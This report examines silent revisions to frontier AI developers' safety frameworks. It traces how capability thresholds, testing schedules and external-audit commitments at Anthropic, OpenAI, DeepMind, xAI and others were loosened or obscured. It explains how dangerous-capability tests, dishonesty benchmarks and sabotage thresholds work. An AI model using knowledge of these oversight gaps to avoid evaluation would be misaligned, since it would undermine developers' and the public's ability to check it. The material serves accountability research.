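# Silent revisions to thresholds in frontier AI safety policies

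## What safety frameworks promise and what counts as a silent revision

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which abilities would make a model capable of causing a catastrophe, how the developer will test for those abilities, and what it must do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

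Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them, and several do so often. They usually publish some explanation of their changes, but it can omit changes that matter. Which changes it can omit depends on how the parts of a framework relate to each other.

### From a test result to a consequence

Most frameworks center on a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (the capability threshold), the developer will put certain security and deployment measures in place (the required safeguards). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states this promise in general terms, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its design, so they have to test whether it has reached the threshold and therefore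 requires the safeguards.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

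Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Some of the biological tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software it has, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have reached High.

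Staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can find that the model has not crossed it even if the model scored high, or it can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts. If the group finds that the model is at High, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard, and it must have misuse safeguards that meet the same standard before anyone outside the company gets the model. The group then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject it. If the model is at Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

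Each link in this chain is defined by wording that a revision can change. For example, the threshold would rise if OpenAI replaced "2021" with "2025" in the definition of High. A novice in 2025 already had much better tools, so a model would have to add more help to reach the threshold. The label, the tests and the safeguards would look the same as before.

OpenAI has since had to deal with the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached that level. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. By mid-August OpenAI had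 paused one kind of training for about two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also begun to rewrite the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer fits its systems.

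In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not published a successor by early December 2026, three months after it put Astra at that level. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on whether "expect" counts as a commitment, and an outsider who wants to track revisions needs a rule for such words.

### Where the frameworks came from

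METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting held that same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Naver and Magic published theirs that summer. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA published theirs in the first seventeen days of February 2025, bringing the total to twelve developers.

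The policies differ more than their common origin suggests. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. All twelve included some provision for updates. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first version as a "living document", and Anthropic (2026) has used the same phrase. A revision is therefore not a breach in itself, since the developers said from the start that they would revise their policies. That was to be expected given how little anyone knew in 2023 about testing for these abilities.

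Seven of the twelve companies have issued at least one new version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected and dated every public version up to September 2026. The table lists 26 versions, which makes nineteen revisions. The other five companies, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA, had each published only one version.

| Developer | Framework | Versions and dates | Position as of |
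|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) | December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025); rewrite announced 18 Aug 2026 | December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | September 2026 |
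| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, from version 2 Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) | September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | first version (8 Feb 2025); second version (Feb 2026) | September 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, from December 2025 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); then 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 | September 2026 |
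| Naver | AI Safety Framework | first version (17 Jun 2024); 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) | September 2026 |

Anthropic's row is the most certain because the company keeps a public list of versions. It last updated that list on 2 December, and version 3.4 was still the newest entry (Anthropic, 2026). xAI doesn't number its versions, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

### Which changes count

Most edits to a long policy document are harmless, such as fixing a typo or renumbering a section. To separate these from the edits that matter, Zhu breaks a framework into commitments, single statements in which the developer binds itself to a practice, and checks whether each one binds the developer differently in the new version.

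Under this definition, a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible for it, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. A material change is a weakening if it binds the developer less than before and a strengthening if it binds the developer more. Dropping a commitment counts as a weakening.

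Zhu ranks words like "expect" by strength of obligation. The top tier is "must", "will" and "commit to", together with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". The second is "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third is "may" and "consider", and the lowest is "recommend". A change from one tier to another is material even if the rest of the sentence is unchanged. OpenAI's remark about updating before Critical is therefore a commitment, in the second tier.

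Some of Zhu's rules are more debatable. Zhu treats a list that opens with "including" as part of the obligation, so deleting an item is a material change, but treats a list that opens with "for example" as only illustration. Lawyers read texts this way, but the people who draft safety frameworks may not choose between the two phrases as carefully, and a developer could fairly object that it never meant to promise each item on a list. Still, a rule that anyone can apply and contest is better than a reader's impression that a document has become softer.

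A commitment missing from a framework may also have moved to a companion document, a separate policy that several developers publish alongside the framework. OpenAI (2026), for example, issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A reader has to search these companion documents before concluding that the developer has dropped a commitment.

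### Unannounced, vaguely announced, and merely unwelcome

A revision account is the developer's own published statement of what it changed. It can be a changelog inside the document, an announcement post, or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every difference between two versions. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework with a list of twelve numbered changes. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy with a long post about the reasoning behind it. News reports and remarks by employees speaking for themselves do not count, because the account includes only what the developer has told the public.

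A silent revision is a material change that the revision account does not identify. Zhu's test is whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. In a footnote to version 2, for example, OpenAI wrote that models it fine-tunes or otherwise derives from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have grown significantly. None of the twelve items in its change log covers this.

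Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that he wrote at the time that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which slightly overstates the footnote, given its exception. The new text was public, but the revision still counts as silent because the list of changes left it out. That doesn't imply a motive, since whoever wrote the list may have thought the footnote too small to include.

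Vague announcements are harder to classify. Microsoft's 2026 changelog has an entry that reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The company had previously committed to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the new interval is at least every twelve months. Readers can tell from the entry that the interval changed, but not whether it became longer or shorter. Such a change is partly announced, because the developer has said what kind of thing changed but not how. The line between partly and fully announced changes is blurry, and when Zhu had two more AI models reclassify a sample of changes, nearly all the disagreements about announcement were over that line. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how much goes unannounced has to say whether it counts these cases as announced.

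Developers also openly announce some changes that critics dislike. Meta's framework used to prescribe "Do not release" for a model at its High threshold. Version 2 changed the measure to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta recorded this in its change log. The change is a weakening in the sense defined above, and arguably a serious one, but it is not a silent revision, because Meta disclosed it properly. Critics can dispute the substance of an announced weakening, whereas the first objection to a silent one is that it keeps people from having that debate.

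All of this can happen in one revision, so it makes little sense to call a whole version silent or open. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up the promise to pause on its own, but it did not identify the removal of a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies can also strengthen a policy without announcing it.

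xAI is a separate case. It has revised its framework four times and published no account of any of the revisions. Zhu keeps these changes apart from the silent ones, because there is no account to compare them with. For a reader the position is, if anything, worse.

### Why the old text matters

A developer's account of its revisions may be incomplete, and reading the new framework alone does not reveal what is missing. Microsoft's current commitment to discuss improvements at least every twelve months sounds diligent to someone who doesn't know that the earlier version said six months. A removed commitment is even harder to spot because the new text contains no trace of it. Zhu points out that auditors, who check a developer's conduct against its stated policy, take every silent change as the new baseline if they have only the current text, and so can certify full compliance with a weakened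 commitment.

The comparison therefore requires both texts, and a version number does not guarantee that the reader has the right ones. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. In version 1.1 of its framework, however, Meta narrowed the scope of the whole document by deleting the words that covered models that match, but do not exceed, the most capable ones available. Two people who downloaded version 1.1 in February and in April 2025 could therefore have different commitments under the same label.

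Sometimes the earlier versions of a policy are no longer available. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. All three revisions altered risk tiers or thresholds. When Zhu went to collect the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts them, so outsiders have only the company's description of the changes and cannot check it.

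## Changes to the capability thresholds themselves

If both the old and new versions of a framework are available, outsiders can compare how the developer defines each capability threshold. A new definition may raise the threshold, so that a model must be more capable to reach it, or lower it. Often it doesn't clearly do either, and only makes it harder to check whether a model has reached the threshold.

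### Thresholds that lost a number

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development so much that overall progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with "2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, covers only a model that "has been used" in this way and replaces "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts the change as a weakening that was only partly announced, because DeepMind disclosed that definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer.

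Zhu's note on the case is about the missing factor of two, which is weak evidence by Zhu's own rules. DeepMind gave the figure only as an example, after "e.g.", so it never strictly required progress to double. But "2x" was the only indication of how much acceleration counted as substantial, and without it outsiders have no standard to compare a measurement with.

The change of verb is a better reason to call this a weakening, because it raises the threshold. Under the old wording, a model met the threshold if someone could use it to accelerate AI development that much. Under the new wording, it meets the threshold only after someone has actually done so, which is late for a threshold that is supposed to give warning. The new baseline could raise or lower the threshold. If "historical" includes the slower years before 2020, a smaller acceleration is enough, but if it includes the most recent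 years, when AI tools were already helping, a larger one is needed.

Meta made a related edit in early 2025, when it replaced a file without changing the version label. Meta's framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new". The edit changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of that term, which turned an exhaustive list into a list of examples. Zhu judged the edit not material, but it seems at least as defensible to call it material, since more outcomes can now qualify as net new, which would slightly lower the threshold.

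xAI removed a number altogether. In its framework of December 2025, the criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure asserts something it otherwise treats as false. xAI also planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. In the June 2026 version it wrote instead that it applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, "incorporating a margin of security", to determine whether the risk is acceptable. As with its other revisions, it published no account of the change.

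The old criterion was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would have passed. But an outsider with access to the model could run the benchmark and compare the result with the published limit. Under the new criterion, xAI's internal standard might be stricter or looser. European Union law uses the term "systemic risk", so xAI may have rewritten the passage with regulators in mind. Zhu codes this change as a weakening too, though the text alone shows only that outsiders can no longer test whether a model meets the criterion.

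### Fewer levels and fewer subjects

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 2, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion, and it announced both changes.

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part in its work. That is largely right for release decisions. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and version 2 does not apply its required safeguards to models below High, so cutting the two lower levels did not by itself change the threshold for release. But it did give the public less information about models below High. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium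 for both persuasion and CBRN weapons, so outsiders could see that the model was getting closer to High. A model described only as "below High" could be just under the threshold or far below it.

Dropping persuasion had a larger effect. Under the first version, a model reached High if it could produce content as effective as a top presidential campaign. For version 2, OpenAI decided to track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It chose to address persuasion instead through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

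There is a reasonable case for this change. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, whereas the damage from persuasive AI is mostly slow and spread out. A company may also learn more about that damage by watching how people use a model than by testing the model before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be very dangerous for children or for people living under authoritarian governments. Rules about use also apply only after a model is released. The persuasive power of a presidential campaign reaches no threshold under version 2, but before the revision it would have put a model at High, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before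 releasing it.

Anthropic never had a threshold for persuasion. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company explained that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. In the same document, it promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it could not yet define a threshold. The only entry was cyber operations, such as discovering new chains of software flaws and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to consulting experts, testing its models before or after release, and documenting important results, so that it could work out the threshold and safeguards in a later version of the policy.

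Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this promise without announcement. The change moved no existing threshold, because the list was explicitly for capabilities without one, but it removed Anthropic's published route to setting a threshold for cyber operations. The policy's table of thresholds has had no cyber entry since then, including in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI does have a cybersecurity threshold, and it placed a model at its Critical level about six months after Anthropic's revision.

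### Who could build what, and how bad it would be

Anthropic's weapons thresholds show how a revision can raise a threshold in one respect and lower it in another. Version 2.1 of its policy had two, both covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower, CBRN-3, concerned a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year, and the online resources available in 2023. The higher, CBRN-4, concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic explained this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

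In version 3.0 the company renamed these thresholds "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both, leaving only chemical and biological weapons in its table. The entry for non-novel weapons still describes people with basic technical backgrounds. It now also requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which narrows the threshold, and it gives no comparison year, which makes the threshold less precise.

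One change lowered the threshold for novel weapons and another raised it. The threshold no longer requires a state program, so help to any moderately resourced team with expert backing can count. But the weapon must now have the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons again, "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 defines it much more specifically, though its changelog lists no change to it. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. With the model's help, the team could do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it.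 With only the AI of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

Neither version 3.0's threshold nor version 3.4's is simply stricter, as two hypothetical models show. The first model saves an expert team months of work on a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, but the team still needs its specialist. That model could meet the threshold in version 3.0 but not the one in version 3.4. The second model replaces the specialist entirely, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, and meets only the version 3.4 threshold. Zhu counts changes that strengthen a threshold in some ways and weaken it in others as weakenings, and flags them as mixed. This is a convention and does not settle which effect is larger.

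The new definition is easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator knows what kind of team to imagine and what to compare it with. Anthropic's one-line explanation includes none of this. But the company published a redline, and its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on the updated threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any other. In version 2.1, the threshold had two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could take over all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The upper level, AI R&D-5, was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which the company quantified.

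Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. The company would consider AI R&D-5 reached if it observed or projected two years of such progress in a single year, which is 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold as Anthropic rounded it. The figure was uncertain because the factor for improvements after training was an informal estimate, but an outsider could recalculate it and dispute it.

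Version 3.0 replaced the two thresholds with one, which the company would treat as reached once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into a single year. The new version dropped the 1,000-fold figure and the level for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

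That difficulty is a legitimate reason to replace a threshold, but it would also be expected when a model is close to crossing one, and an outsider can't easily tell the two situations apart. Version 3.0 still covers part of what AI R&D-4 was meant to address, in a separate entry for AI systems that are in a position to sabotage high-stakes work. But the threshold for research automation itself is now higher, since a model can replace entry-level researchers without reaching it.

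In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set out two ways to cross the threshold. The first requires that the company's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, compared with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

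Anthropic explained on its website that readers had found it unclear whether compressing two years into one meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. The company said it had meant the former. It described the update on the website as minor, with no significant change to the substance, but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the revision of this threshold "involves some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because the revision also replaced a fixed historical baseline, the years 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

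In July, Anthropic changed the baseline again in version 3.4. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI and also twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" that it observed before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also be one that "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas previously it only had to be one that could. Both edits raise the threshold. Anthropic's changelog explains the first at some length but does not single out the second, which appears in the redline.

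### One model against four readings

Because these gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly factor. In a footnote to version 3.1, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for 9-fold progress overall. A developer that doubled that rate would make two years' progress in one year, which is 81-fold.

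The footnote adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, which can be seen from the same numbers. If doubling productivity also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which is optimistic, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year. Computing power would still grow only 3-fold, because it depends on chips and money, so the total would be 27-fold, well short of 81-fold.

Consider a hypothetical model in a year when other conditions have worsened. Progress was 9-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and it was never faster before AI began to help. Since then, chips have become scarce and good ideas harder to find, so without AI help, computing power and algorithms would each improve only 2-fold this year, for 4-fold progress overall. The model makes researchers more than twice as productive, and algorithms improve 8-fold. With computing power still growing 2-fold, overall progress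 is 16-fold.

| Reading of the threshold | What the model has to bring about | What it brings about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, read as researcher productivity | Researchers get twice as much done | More than twice as much | Over |
| Version 3.0, read as overall progress | 81-fold, two years at the 2018–2024 rate | 16-fold | Under |
| Version 3.1 | 16-fold, twice the rate expected without AI | 16-fold | Over |
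| Version 3.4 | 16-fold, and also 81-fold, twice the fastest earlier rate | 16-fold | Under |

The table assumes that the model can't replace the whole research staff and that the conditions about causes and future acceleration hold. The model is the same in every row. Anthropic issued all three versions between late February and early July 2026, and "double" naturally describes what each requires.

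Anthropic considered a case of this kind in version 3.4 and decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that if other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may well continue at the same pace. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sound as long as the slowdown lasts. If the chip shortage in the example ended, the same model would produce much faster progress at once, and this threshold would not have been triggered beforehand under version 3.4.

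An outsider could check the figure in version 2.1 against public estimates of computing power and efficiency. Version 3.1 depends on a counterfactual that only Anthropic has the internal data to estimate. The second baseline in version 3.4 is an improvement because it is a rate the company has observed, but the policy does not state the rate.

Anthropic raised the threshold in July, then disclosed on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met the raised threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner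 points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The determination is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the definition to stay below the threshold. Anthropic could make it only because the definition includes acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. A developer with the same forecast would still be below the threshold under the wording DeepMind adopted in September 2025.

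## Changes to when and how models are tested

Developers have to test a model to learn whether it has reached a capability threshold, so changes to testing can make the threshold easier or harder to reach in practice, even if its wording stays the same for years. If a developer tests less often, a model can be over the threshold for longer before anyone knows. If the test is weaker, a dangerous model can pass it.

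Developers record some changes to their testing in their safety frameworks, where readers can find them by comparing versions. They describe other changes only in a blog post or a system card, the report a developer usually publishes about a model when releasing it.

### Testing schedules at Anthropic and Naver

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. The company also had to test every three months, because a finished model can still improve if its developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for some purpose) or gives it better tools.

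The tests also had to include a safety margin, so that they would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that had just passed could be scaled up until its next test without reaching the threshold.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortcomings. It had completed its latest tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder tasks that version 1.0 specified for testing autonomy. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it said it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It judged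 that all four shortcomings had posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0, published the same day, kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. That is plausible, since the company said it had used the three extra days to improve its tests. But Anthropic also missed a deadline and then gave itself a longer one, and outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it.

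The new schedule was also less definite than it looked. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment, and would carry out a comprehensive one if it found that effective compute had grown fourfold or that six months of improvements had accumulated. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post published at the time, objected that "routinely" was undefined. If the company checked every two months, one check could fall at five and a half months, before a comprehensive assessment was due, and the next at seven and a half. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. That was probably the intention, but the text did not guarantee it.

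Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk from all its deployed models together. Zhu treats these reports as the replacement for the old trigger and codes the change as a weakening that was only partly announced. Anthropic's post gave the new schedule but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger.

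A calendar-based schedule does not speed up when progress does. By Anthropic's 2024 estimates, more computing power and more efficient algorithms together raised effective compute about 12-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months, so a six-month deadline would come first. If two years of such growth happened in one, a fourfold increase would take a little over three months, and a company that reported every six months could see almost 12-fold growth between reports.

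One advantage of the calendar schedule is that outsiders can see whether a Risk Report comes out on time. Only Anthropic could tell when effective compute had grown fourfold, and it had to infer this from performance on automated tests.

Anthropic has since adjusted what the reports cover. Version 3.1 changed the comparison that decides whether a Risk Report must cover a model used only inside the company. Zhu found that this change appears in the redline but not in the changelog or the website entry. In the website entry for version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Readers can't tell from this whether Anthropic now has to issue such updates more or less often.

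Naver, the South Korean internet company, dropped its fixed testing interval. In 2024 it aimed to have its AI systems evaluated quarterly, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Under Version 2.0, from July 2026, assessments take place before launch and evaluations afterwards. Zhu counts this as an announced weakening because Naver's press release said that the company was replacing "a single performance-based criterion" with several others. That sentence covers the sixfold rule, but a reader would not learn from it that the quarterly goal had been dropped too. The comparison is less certain than the one for Anthropic because the original goal was a fairly weak commitment and Naver published only a summary of its 2024 framework in English.

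### Which models OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required more frequent testing than Anthropic's first policy did. OpenAI was to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Version 2 has no such trigger. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a suitable point during development to test it. OpenAI promised "clearer operational guidance on how we evaluate, govern, and disclose" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). None of the twelve items in the change log mentions the end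 of the twofold rule.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. A trigger tied to computing power could therefore miss important improvements, which is a reasonable argument for dropping it. But the old commitment to catch any non-trivial change in capability already covered such improvements, and OpenAI could have kept that commitment.

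The footnote that Steven Adler criticized further narrowed what OpenAI has to test. It ordinarily exempts models derived from one below High from additional safety measures, and it covers distilled and quantized models as well as fine-tuned ones. A distilled model is trained to imitate another, usually larger model, while quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.

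The exemption is sensible for quantized models, because storing a model's weights less precisely is unlikely to make it more dangerous. It is harder to defend for fine-tuned models, since developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at something. The footnote makes an exception if there is reason to believe that capabilities have grown significantly, but the most reliable way to find out whether they have is to test the model.

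Fortune reported that Adler was "overall happy" to see the update and noted that OpenAI had not strictly been required to make it. OpenAI did respond to a related criticism, that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, its head of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. His answer addresses the speed of testing but not which derived models OpenAI tests.

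OpenAI also changed how it uses fine-tuning in testing. Under the 2023 framework, it was to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to see the worst the model could do. Under version 2, it tests a version that almost never refuses requests. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI should do if it plans to release the model's weights, which would let anyone modify the model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claimed that OpenAI had ignored the earlier commitment to fine-tuning. If so, the revision brought the text closer to what the company was already doing.

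OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in 2025, to test whether an attacker could make the model reach the High threshold in cybersecurity or in biological and chemical weapons. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI had set conditions on the review, including that METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

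### Who else gets to test

In 2023 OpenAI committed to having qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. It separately committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to the models it released, so that others could test them in more depth.

In version 2, OpenAI works with third parties to test capabilities only "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also choose to ask for independent expert opinions. Zhu classifies the change to external access as a silent weakening, because OpenAI does not mention external or government access in either the change log or the announcement.

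*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored its commitment to audits. The point about honesty is fair, but outsiders can no longer cite the commitment and ask why no audit has appeared. A developer that tests only at its own discretion can decline every request without breaking its framework.

OpenAI has also used this discretion to involve outsiders. When it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organizations of its choosing to test the model.

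xAI weakened a similar commitment in August 2025, when it replaced a promise of external testing of its safeguards.

### Changes that leave the framework's text alone

Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without revising its policy. Version 1.0 of the policy had set the threshold at success on more than half of a class of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and it listed five examples. Anthropic later acknowledged that version 1.0 could be read as requiring a revision, but maintained that the new tests were better.

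*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first accused the company of quietly treating this threshold as only a warning line in its test report on Claude 3 Opus. It withdrew the accusation after another reader went through the documents and concluded that the threshold applied to the whole class of tasks, while the warning line applied only to the five examples. People who study these policies closely can disagree about what the threshold was, so a casual reader has little chance of noticing that a test has changed.

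The same reader also doubted that five tasks made a good warning line. A model that would succeed on 60 percent of all tasks in the class is over the threshold, but if its results on different tasks are independent, it has nearly a one-in-three chance of succeeding on no more than two of the five. The reader suggested that Anthropic may have hoped to compensate by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in one try out of ten. Details like these can affect the result as much as the threshold.

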